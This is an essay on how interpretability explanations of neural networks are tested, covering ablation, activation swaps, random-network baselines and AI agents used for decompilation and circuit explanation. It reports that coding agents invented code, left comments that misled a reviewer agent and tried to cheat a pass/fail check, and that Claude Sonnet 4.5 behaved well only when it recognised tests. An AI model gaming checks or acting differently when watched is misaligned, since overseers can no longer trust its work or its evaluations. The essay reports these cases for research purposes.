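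*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper about false findings, shows how these tests can fail in a tiny system. The input X is 0 or 1, two parts A and B each copy it, and the output is A OR B, which always equals X. If a researcher sets either part to 0, the output stays correct because the other part still carries the input. Removing one part at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters. Someone who looked for a sufficient part would find that A and B each qualify, and choosing the smaller explanation wouldn't help because they are the same size.

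Larger networks do this too. Other parts sometimes compensate when researchers ablate one that seemed important, which is known as the hydra effect.

Ablation can also make a part look more relevant than it is, because a part can be indispensable for a task without being specific to it, as with the "Donkey Kong" transistors. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for the network circuits behind six tasks, including addition and school science questions, in five language models. When they built the circuits from attention heads and whole layers of neurons, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With a second method of finding circuits, the difference was 5.4 points.

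Circuits built from single neurons were much more specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but varied from one example to the next. The neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples typically made up about 4% of the circuit for any one example, compared with 78 to 89% for the coarser parts.

The two methods also found different circuits for the same task. On a scale where 1 means identical, their coarser circuits had an overlap of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 between the first method's circuits for two different tasks.

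### Swapping activations, step by step

Interchange interventions, the swaps that Gupta and colleagues used to train the InterpBench networks, let researchers predict a specific new output rather than just damage. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a task whose input is two pairs of shapes. The correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

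Suppose researchers suspect that a certain group of neurons holds the result for the second pair.

1. They run the network on triangle–triangle and triangle–square. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false".
2. They run it on square–pentagon and pentagon–pentagon and record the activations of the suspected neurons. Only the second pair matches, so the answer is again "false".
3. They run the first input again, but set the suspected neurons to the recorded values.

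The algorithm now counts both pairs as matching, so the network should answer "true". Neither input produces that answer by itself, so if the network gives it, that is good evidence that the neurons hold the result for the second pair. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, and so 6,561 combinations of a first and a second input. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

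A swap also exposes parts that compensated for each other. If X is 0 and A gets its value from a run in which X was 1, the output becomes 1. An explanation that leaves out A predicts 0, so it fails. Similarly, a swap on B rules out an explanation that leaves out B. These tests were easy because the example's inventors knew where to swap. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that in a large network, redundant routes may matter only in some contexts, and nobody knows beforehand which interventions will reveal them.

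Swaps have other weaknesses. The inserted activations may act through a normally dormant route, so the output changes as predicted but for the wrong reason. Several different algorithms can also have perfect accuracy on the same network. The paper also cites a proof by Sutter and colleagues that existing methods of this kind can find explanations even for random networks.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing replaces activations in ways that should not change the network's behaviour if the researchers' hypothesis is right. For each part of the network, they take activations from another input that is equivalent under their hypothesis. In the shapes example, the neurons for the second pair could get their values from any input whose second pair doesn't match, such as one with square–pentagon in place of triangle–square. Neurons that are irrelevant under the hypothesis could get values from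 any input. If the answers get worse, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete.

This would also expose the redundant parts A and B. If only A mattered, B could take its value from any input without changing the output. But when X is 0, B will sometimes be 1, and the output will be wrong. Setting B to 0 did not reveal this, so the result of an ablation can depend on the replacement value.

But scrubbing doesn't penalise a hypothesis for unnecessary detail. Suppose someone claims that the neurons store the exact shapes in the second pair, when they only store whether the shapes match. To test this claim, scrubbing would replace the neurons' activations only with those from inputs that have the same second pair. That would change nothing, so the claim would pass.

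Scrubbing and swapping also tend to check only the final output, so Palumbo and colleagues propose comparing each intermediate step too, both on its own and together with all the steps before it. An explanation with twenty steps, each right on 95% of inputs, could still get at least one step wrong on every input.

### The dead salmon and the random network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signals seemed related to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests will produce about 50 false alarms.

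*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. Studies have reported plausible findings from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, for probes, sparse autoencoders and methods of finding network circuits, among others. The paper's proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the network and see whether the real one does better. If k of B random copies score at least as well as the real network, the p-value is

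p = (1 + k)/(B + 1).

Twenty copies are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

The paper tried this with probes on BERT, a language model from 2018. The first probes classified film reviews as positive or negative. On every layer of the trained model they did much better than guessing, but on none did they do significantly better than probes on the same layer of 100 copies with random weights. When the task was identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies.

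In a third experiment, probes used the small language model Pythia-160m to estimate the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random copies kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the later layers. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and probes could still recover about 38% after the random layers. The final layers of the trained model did clearly better, so training the later layers had added something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

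A probe can score well on random layers because they scramble the input without erasing it. It can learn to recognise the scrambled form of "terrible" even if the network does nothing useful with the word. Codebreakers had little need for a separate baseline because they could see what wrong settings produced.

The paper calls comparison with random networks a low bar. Passing this test suggests that training produced the pattern, but the network may not use it.

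### Tens of thousands of explanations for one network

More than one explanation can pass every available test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for a program to try every possible circuit in it.

They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, by choosing a dividing line between activations that count as 0 and activations that count as 1. This gave 45,543 valid interpretations, an average of 535.8 per circuit. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and searched for places in the network where each might be. Both algorithms fitted, in a total of 159 ways, all with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

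Some of these explanations differ less than the totals suggest. In another of the paper's networks, one explanation assigns "at least one input is 1" and "not both inputs are 1" to two neurons. A second assigns the opposites to the same two neurons, which is much the same account. Other explanations conflict because they assign the same step to different neurons.

XOR also has only four inputs, apart from added random noise, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. In line with this, the number of explanations fell when a network had to learn up to four logic gates at once. But the number rose with network size. The median went from 38 interpreted circuits to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network in that experiment had exactly one.

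The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that language models may be different, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale has to show why.

In language models, at least some of the variety seems harmless. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a copying task in five Pythia models, in which the model sees A B C D and later A B C, and has to continue with D. They varied how common the tokens were and extracted 75 network circuits. The circuits for common and rare tokens had different connections, but repeated searches with the same kind of token also gave different circuits. Connections found with one kind of token also worked for the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least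 99% of the circuits' performance.

As a control, the team trained small networks to follow two different rules and confirmed by ablation that six of them used different parts for each rule. Their tests did detect the difference in these networks. They conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits. They did not test for differences within a single attention head or layer of neurons.

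*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* tests whether two networks share an algorithm without choosing a circuit. It checks whether suitable changes to one network can make its activations resemble the other's.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues also discuss the pragmatic reply that several valid explanations are acceptable if each serves a stated purpose, such as predicting or controlling the network. Physicists accept something similar in classical mechanics, where two formulations describe the world differently but make identical predictions.

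The reply is convincing for some purposes. A codebreaker who only wants to read messages can use any rotor wiring that deciphers them. But a historian of the Antikythera mechanism wants to know which gears the maker cut. Similarly, all 45,543 interpretations are equally good for predicting XOR, but they may not be equally good for predicting the effect of altering a particular neuron.

The purpose also has to be one that researchers can test. If they want to know how a network will behave in unfamiliar situations, explanations that agree on every test so far may disagree about those situations. Having several competing explanations is then a practical problem too.

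### How much of a behaviour does a circuit explain?

Barez and colleagues write that a neural network circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once. They say it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour, but they cite no study for this figure.

The percentage depends partly on the researchers' choices. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, looked for the smallest circuit that reached at least 85%, so a result near 85% mainly reflects that target. A common way to calculate such a score is

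(m_patched − m_corrupt) / (m_clean − m_corrupt),

where m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer. It is m_clean on the normal input and m_corrupt on an altered input without the relevant information. For m_patched, researchers run the altered input but restore the circuit's normal activations. If the three values are 4, −1 and 3, the score is (3 + 1)/(4 + 1), or 80%.

An average score of 80% could mean the circuit explains most of the behaviour on every input, or all of it on most inputs and none on the rest. The score also depends on what counts as part of the circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, even if the search selected only one. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, compared with keeping only the selected connections.

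### Ranking the checks

The table orders the checks from weakest to strongest, by how many kinds of wrong explanation each is likely to expose.

| Check on a network | Closest historical counterpart |
|---|---|
| A pattern looks meaningful | Transistors that seem tuned to the brightness of a pixel |
| The pattern is clearer than in random networks | Repeats in the Lorenz key that are more common than chance |
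| Removing a part harms the behaviour | Transistors without which Donkey Kong fails |
| The part is enough by itself | A working replica of an incomplete device |
| Swaps and scrubbing have the predicted effects | Changing the Mifare register one bit at a time |
| Predictions made in advance hold for new inputs and new swaps | Reading new messages with the same wiring |

The order is approximate. A thousand careful ablations may be better evidence than a single swap, and testing predictions about outputs alone can miss a fault that a swap would reveal.

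Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, also give the highest rank to predictions tested through new experiments or real-world trials. They give a lower rank to a check that guards against experts persuading themselves that a plausible story is true when they judge explanations. In their example, a study of heart disease, biologists reviewed gene interactions without knowing which were an algorithm's top candidates and which were mid-ranked or random ones added as decoys.

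## Time, people and tools

The total work of producing and checking a reconstruction varies enormously. The table compares the main cases, and a dash means the elapsed time is undocumented.

| Case | Size | People | Elapsed time | Decisive tool | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mifare Classic | Several thousand gates | Four | – | Template matching and recorded communication | Cipher and random number generator only, by choice |
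| MOS 6502 | 3,510 transistors | Three | A month of tracing, about six months with the simulation | Tracing software | All transistors and connections |
| iPhone 7 chip | 5,046 gates | Klix and colleagues | Months | Netlist software and a simulation | 83% of gates assigned to units |
| Enigma | Three rotors and a reflector | Mainly Rejewski | One winter | Permutation theory and purchased key lists | All the wiring |
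| Lorenz | Twelve wheels | Tiltman, Tutte, then their whole section | More than four months | Two messages with one key | All the wheels and their movement |
| Antikythera mechanism | 30 surviving gears | Several teams | Over a century | X-ray tomography | Functions of 29 surviving gears, but little of the planetary gearing |
| Evolved circuit | 32 cells | Thompson and Layzell | – | Ablation and an ancestor of the circuit | Two of three parts |
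| Modulo 113 network | 512 neurons, plus attention | Nanda and colleagues | – | Fourier transform | Frequencies and scoring, while the way it combines inputs is disputed |
| Quotation marks in a weight-sparse model | 12 nodes | One | About a day | Automatic search for the circuit | The whole network circuit |

The times are only roughly comparable. The figure for the 6502 doesn't include the two months the group spent on automatic methods before giving them up, and the figure of one winter for Rejewski doesn't include the work of obtaining the key lists.

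### Size and effort

A large artifact can be manageable if it repeats a few standard parts, as the Mifare chip does. Nohl and colleagues argue that their method is feasible for large chips too, since most of it is automated. Their target was also fairly easy because the cipher was highly structured and the maker had added nothing to obscure it. Repetition helps less with later stages of reverse engineering, such as working out what the iPhone chip's adders and registers were for.

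The Antikythera mechanism is tiny by comparison, but much of it is missing. Investigators can count the surviving teeth more carefully, but no amount of work on the known fragments will recover the lost gears.

A neural network can be hard to explain even when it is small and none of it is missing. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on algorithmic tasks. The largest one that the center believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. This is a demanding standard, and by a looser one researchers have understood bigger networks, such as the one that adds modulo 113. Still, the result suggests that parameter count is a poor way to estimate how much work it takes to understand a network.

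### Rebuilding the source code of games

Software reverse engineers have had decades to automate the routine parts of their work. A disassembler turns the bytes of a compiled program into a list of processor instructions. A decompiler produces approximate source code, with loops and conditions in place of jumps between instructions. These tools also map which blocks of code can follow one another and where the program uses each value. On a large program, this analysis can run for hours before a person starts work.

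Some hobbyists reverse engineer video games through matching decompilation, which means writing source code that the original compiler turns into exactly the same bytes as the published game. Players use the result to port games to new machines, modify them or look for glitches. In Koebler's 404 Media article *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026), the administrator of the hobbyist site decomp.dev says that even a moderately sized game used to take several contributors years.

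AI agents quickly changed that. The matched share of the code for the game Snowboard Kids 2 rose from 20% to 25% between 3 September and 17 November 2025, according to a progress chart reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. By 2 December, with agents doing much of the work, it had reached 45%, rising 20 times as fast as before. Some of that gain came from easy functions, because a script gave the agents the simplest ones first.

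On 15 October 2026, decomp.dev announced that it was closing. Its administrator wrote that AI could speed up decompilation significantly but had broken its community side. People were taking unfinished projects, having AI complete them and releasing barely working versions. The site's progress percentages had once motivated volunteers, but some people now spent tokens just to raise them.

TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) warns against crediting AI alone for decompiling the games. Volunteers had already spent five or six years on many of those in the news that autumn, and the AI agents were mostly finishing what remained. Disassemblers and comparison tools had also matured, and the agents could test their work automatically.

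### Why comparison with the original suits agents

Maurice Heumann started without a test and learned how much it mattered. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes how he rebuilt a popular first-person shooter, which Tom's Hardware identifies as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 in *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* (2026). In the first month, three AI agents rebuilt functions while a fourth reviewed the results, and they got through about 80% of the game. The rebuilt game started, showed its menu and loaded maps, so Heumann and his collaborators thought the code was good.

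The code was very readable, but it was wrong. The agents had used the wrong data types, invented some logic and removed other logic they considered unnecessary. The reviewing agent let many of these changes through because the other agents had left comments justifying them.

Running old games was a better test of the simulated 6502, because the Visual6502 group ran the cartridge's original program unchanged. Heumann's agents wrote the program themselves, so it could run but do something different.

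Heumann concluded that the agents needed an automatic pass-or-fail check for each function. According to Tom's Hardware, they tried to cheat it at first. In the end, 99% of the game's functions were present, and 83% matched the original byte for byte. The project took three months and, by Heumann's estimate, 600 to 700 billion tokens. He put the cost at about €1,200 with subscriptions, or at least $200,000 without them.

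Comparing bytes is a good check for agents because it is fast, needs no human judge and works on one function at a time. An agent can try hundreds of versions overnight and tell whether it is getting closer. The system in *Matching Decompilation as a Verifier-Guided Task for Human-Centered Coding Agents* (2026) reports where the first difference occurs and accepts a change only if the measured match improves. Plausible comments don't affect the result, and a function that matches completely will do what the original did.

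A match still doesn't explain the code. Lewis's *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games* gives the example of a short function that raises any number below four to four, then passes the number to another function. The bytes match, but they don't show why the minimum is four. To find out, someone has to look at where the game uses the function.

### Agents that explain networks

For several years, programs have been able to search for circuits in neural networks. *MechRL* (2026) points out that each search starts from scratch, so work on one behaviour doesn't make the next any easier. It trains agents to do the searching, and they recovered the standard components of every behaviour tested.

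Explaining what those components do has proved harder to automate. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from 84 of the InterpBench networks, where the correct answers are known because the algorithms were planted. An agent receives a network's circuit and some example inputs and outputs. It observes each component, proposes a role for it and tests the proposal by intervening on the network, trying another hypothesis if the test fails. It then gives every component one of five labels, such as "aggregator", describes the component's role in words and says what task the whole circuit performs.

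| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components with the right label | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions, from 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Tasks described correctly | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The descriptions are the most informative measure, and the agents fell furthest short of what they needed on them. The labels are easier than they look, because 72 of the 163 components are "mappers", so labelling every component a mapper would score 44%. An agent might also guess the task from the examples without understanding the network. The stronger models usually formed sensible hypotheses but often tested them badly, with incomplete plans or code that failed. Heumann's agents included later models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, so these scores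 may understate what agents can do now.

Khan and colleagues also used a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinarily trained model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained 8 of the circuit's 10 components correctly. But this model had no planted algorithm to check the explanations against, and the agent might have already known the published analysis.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, encountered both problems when they compared an agent with six published analyses by people. The agent seemed competitive with the experts, though it did not consistently match them. Overall, it did no better than the same model, Claude Opus 4.1, answering in one go from a fixed set of experimental results. On at least one task, the model showed signs of having memorised the published findings.

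Some of the published answers were also doubtful. Researchers had described one attention head in the small language model Pythia-160m as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that disagreed with the published description would have lost marks. The team proposes checking agents without human answers, by testing whether components that supposedly share a function can replace one another. This could expose components that an agent has wrongly grouped together, but components can be interchangeable even if the agent has misdescribed what they do.

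*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes another agent, which chooses which features to study and explains them. According to the paper, verifying explanations still takes a lot of resources.

### A check like matching bytes

Matching decompilation works because a compiler turns the proposed source code into machine code that a program can compare with the original. Nobody has a compiler that turns an explanation of a language model into that model's weights. Tracr compiles programs into networks, but training would generally produce different weights for the same task. Comparing weights directly would be useless for testing an explanation, because a copy of the model would match perfectly without explaining anything.

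The closest equivalent is to replace part of a network with values calculated from an explanation of that part and see whether the network works as well as before. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay by Leo Gao of OpenAI, suggests this test for features and causal scrubbing for network circuits. But Gao reports that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones.

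That is a serious problem for automation. An agent rebuilding a game can match one function at a time, but an agent explaining a neural network can't tell a better explanation from a worse one if every explanation scores zero. If the measure is weak, the agent may score well with a wrong explanation. Agents can still save a great deal of labour by proposing hypotheses and running experiments, but checking their conclusions is much harder to hand over.

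### Is complete understanding worth pursuing?

Reverse engineers rarely reconstruct everything. Nohl and colleagues left most of the Mifare chip alone, and Yona thought working through a whole program was a waste of time. But the codebreakers needed all the wiring. Interpretability researchers disagree about which situation is closer to theirs. Barez and colleagues treat "ambitious" and "pragmatic" interpretability as separate research orientations.

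Gao argues for the ambitious goal of fully understanding networks. A model's behaviour may not reveal whether it is secretly pursuing its own goals, but looking inside it could settle the question. He compares this to using a debugger, which can show a programmer several false assumptions at once, instead of print statements, which reveal a little on each run. Future AI will also probably differ greatly from current models, and a safety method that works for unknown reasons might stop working without warning. Someone who knows why the method works has a better chance of predicting the failure.

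Gao also points to progress. In 2022 researchers explained how a small model picks the right name to complete a sentence. It uses a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. Weight-sparse models can do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (single numbers within a head). Gao acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because his team trained new models to be easier to understand. He hopes that by building a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, researchers would learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

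One commenter replied that complete understanding is unattainable because models absorb more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Looking up only the details relevant to one question doesn't solve this, since a person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. The commenter still wanted the work to continue because its results might apply better to future systems. *AlgZoo* also aims for complete understanding, but argues that researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models. It says networks with a few hundred parameters probably have to become easy to understand before anyone can fully understand one with billions.

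### Working on particular tasks

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team said it was disappointed by the progress of ambitious interpretability work, including its own. It now starts from a practical problem and chooses a "proxy task", a measurable task on current models that tracks progress on that problem. It tries the simplest methods first. Nanda presented the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). He had firsthand experience of detailed reverse engineering, having earlier worked out much of the modulo 113 network.

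The statement's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did not produce a better direction, despite years of investment in them.

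This is good evidence that partial understanding can be useful. But the researchers already knew from the suspicious score that something was wrong, and they had a good idea of what to look for. A problem without such a sign would be harder to turn into a proxy task. The team also warns that it is hard to verify that such a change removes the model's awareness of being tested and doesn't alter its behaviour in some other way.

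The team learned a similar lesson from sparse autoencoders. It had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately they rebuilt activations, without knowing how useful a given improvement was. It learned more from trying them on practical tasks such as detection, where the results were mostly disappointing. It still values autoencoders for discovering things that nobody thought to look for.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody can foresee how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict this before developing their theories. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that researchers who pursue both understanding and a measurable score will end up pursuing only the score. Something similar happened with the percentages on decomp.dev, which people came to pursue instead of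 understanding.

The DeepMind team accepts the danger, and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only a model's explicit statements that it should lie. Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss real deception. But the team argues that proxy tasks can also test understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who did not know the goal tried to find it. The team calls complete reverse engineering one bet among several, and does not ask everyone to stop pursuing it.

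### The case against the mechanistic approach

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that AI models are complex systems, whose behaviour comes from countless weak interactions, and that such systems rarely reduce to simple mechanisms. Meteorologists, for example, predict the weather without following every molecule.

They also doubt that anyone could compress terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough for a person to use. If that were possible, they suggest, developers could probably replace the model with something much smaller. A short explanation would leave out unusual cases, which are often where the risks are.

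Hendrycks and Hiscott's third argument is the field's record. A 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, took months of intensive work to find a group of components involved in one task. Those components did less well when the format of the task changed slightly, so they were only part of the explanation. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons and using them to control the model, without first working out the mechanism.

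The argument about compression is convincing if the goal is to explain a whole language model in a page, but weaker if the goal is to explain one behaviour at a time. The circuit for quotation marks is tiny, but that doesn't mean the rest of the model is unnecessary. Unusual cases remain a problem for explanations of single behaviours, though the explanation for closing brackets did make it possible to predict an error in advance.

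In its later statement, the DeepMind team agrees that near-complete reverse engineering is still far out of reach. But it lists useful partial results, such as finding that models plan ahead and identifying causes of worrying behaviour, so Hendrycks and Hiscott's description of the returns as "roughly nonexistent" seems too harsh. The Sonnet 4.5 example supports their recommendation more than their dismissal of the field, because it involved the kind of tool they favour and, according to the DeepMind team, interpretability researchers were the right people to apply it.

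### Building systems that people already understand

David Krueger questions whether researchers should start with an opaque system. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering* (2022), he contrasts two ways of getting an advanced AI system whose safety people can justify. One is to start with deep learning, which produces capable systems that nobody understands well, and use reverse engineering to try to understand them better. The other is to start with what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls "well-founded AI", which people understand but which is less capable, and improve it with ordinary engineering.

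Krueger thinks that designing understandable systems is better for safety, but that competition pushes companies towards reverse engineering because a company that gives up capability may fall behind. Weight-sparse models are a partial attempt to combine the two approaches, and they need a lot of computing power, which illustrates his point about competition. He is unsure which approach is the easier starting point. Recognising a good explanation might be easier than designing an understandable system, but this would help only if researchers could reliably tell when an explanation was good.

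One commenter objected that a sufficiently complex well-founded system would also be hard to understand. Even a large program with clear names and comments can contain bugs and interactions its engineers never intended, so they would still need something like reverse engineering before using it. The reply was that people's limited ability to understand an explanation of such a system is an obstacle with either approach, and there is no reason to expect reverse engineering to overcome it more easily.
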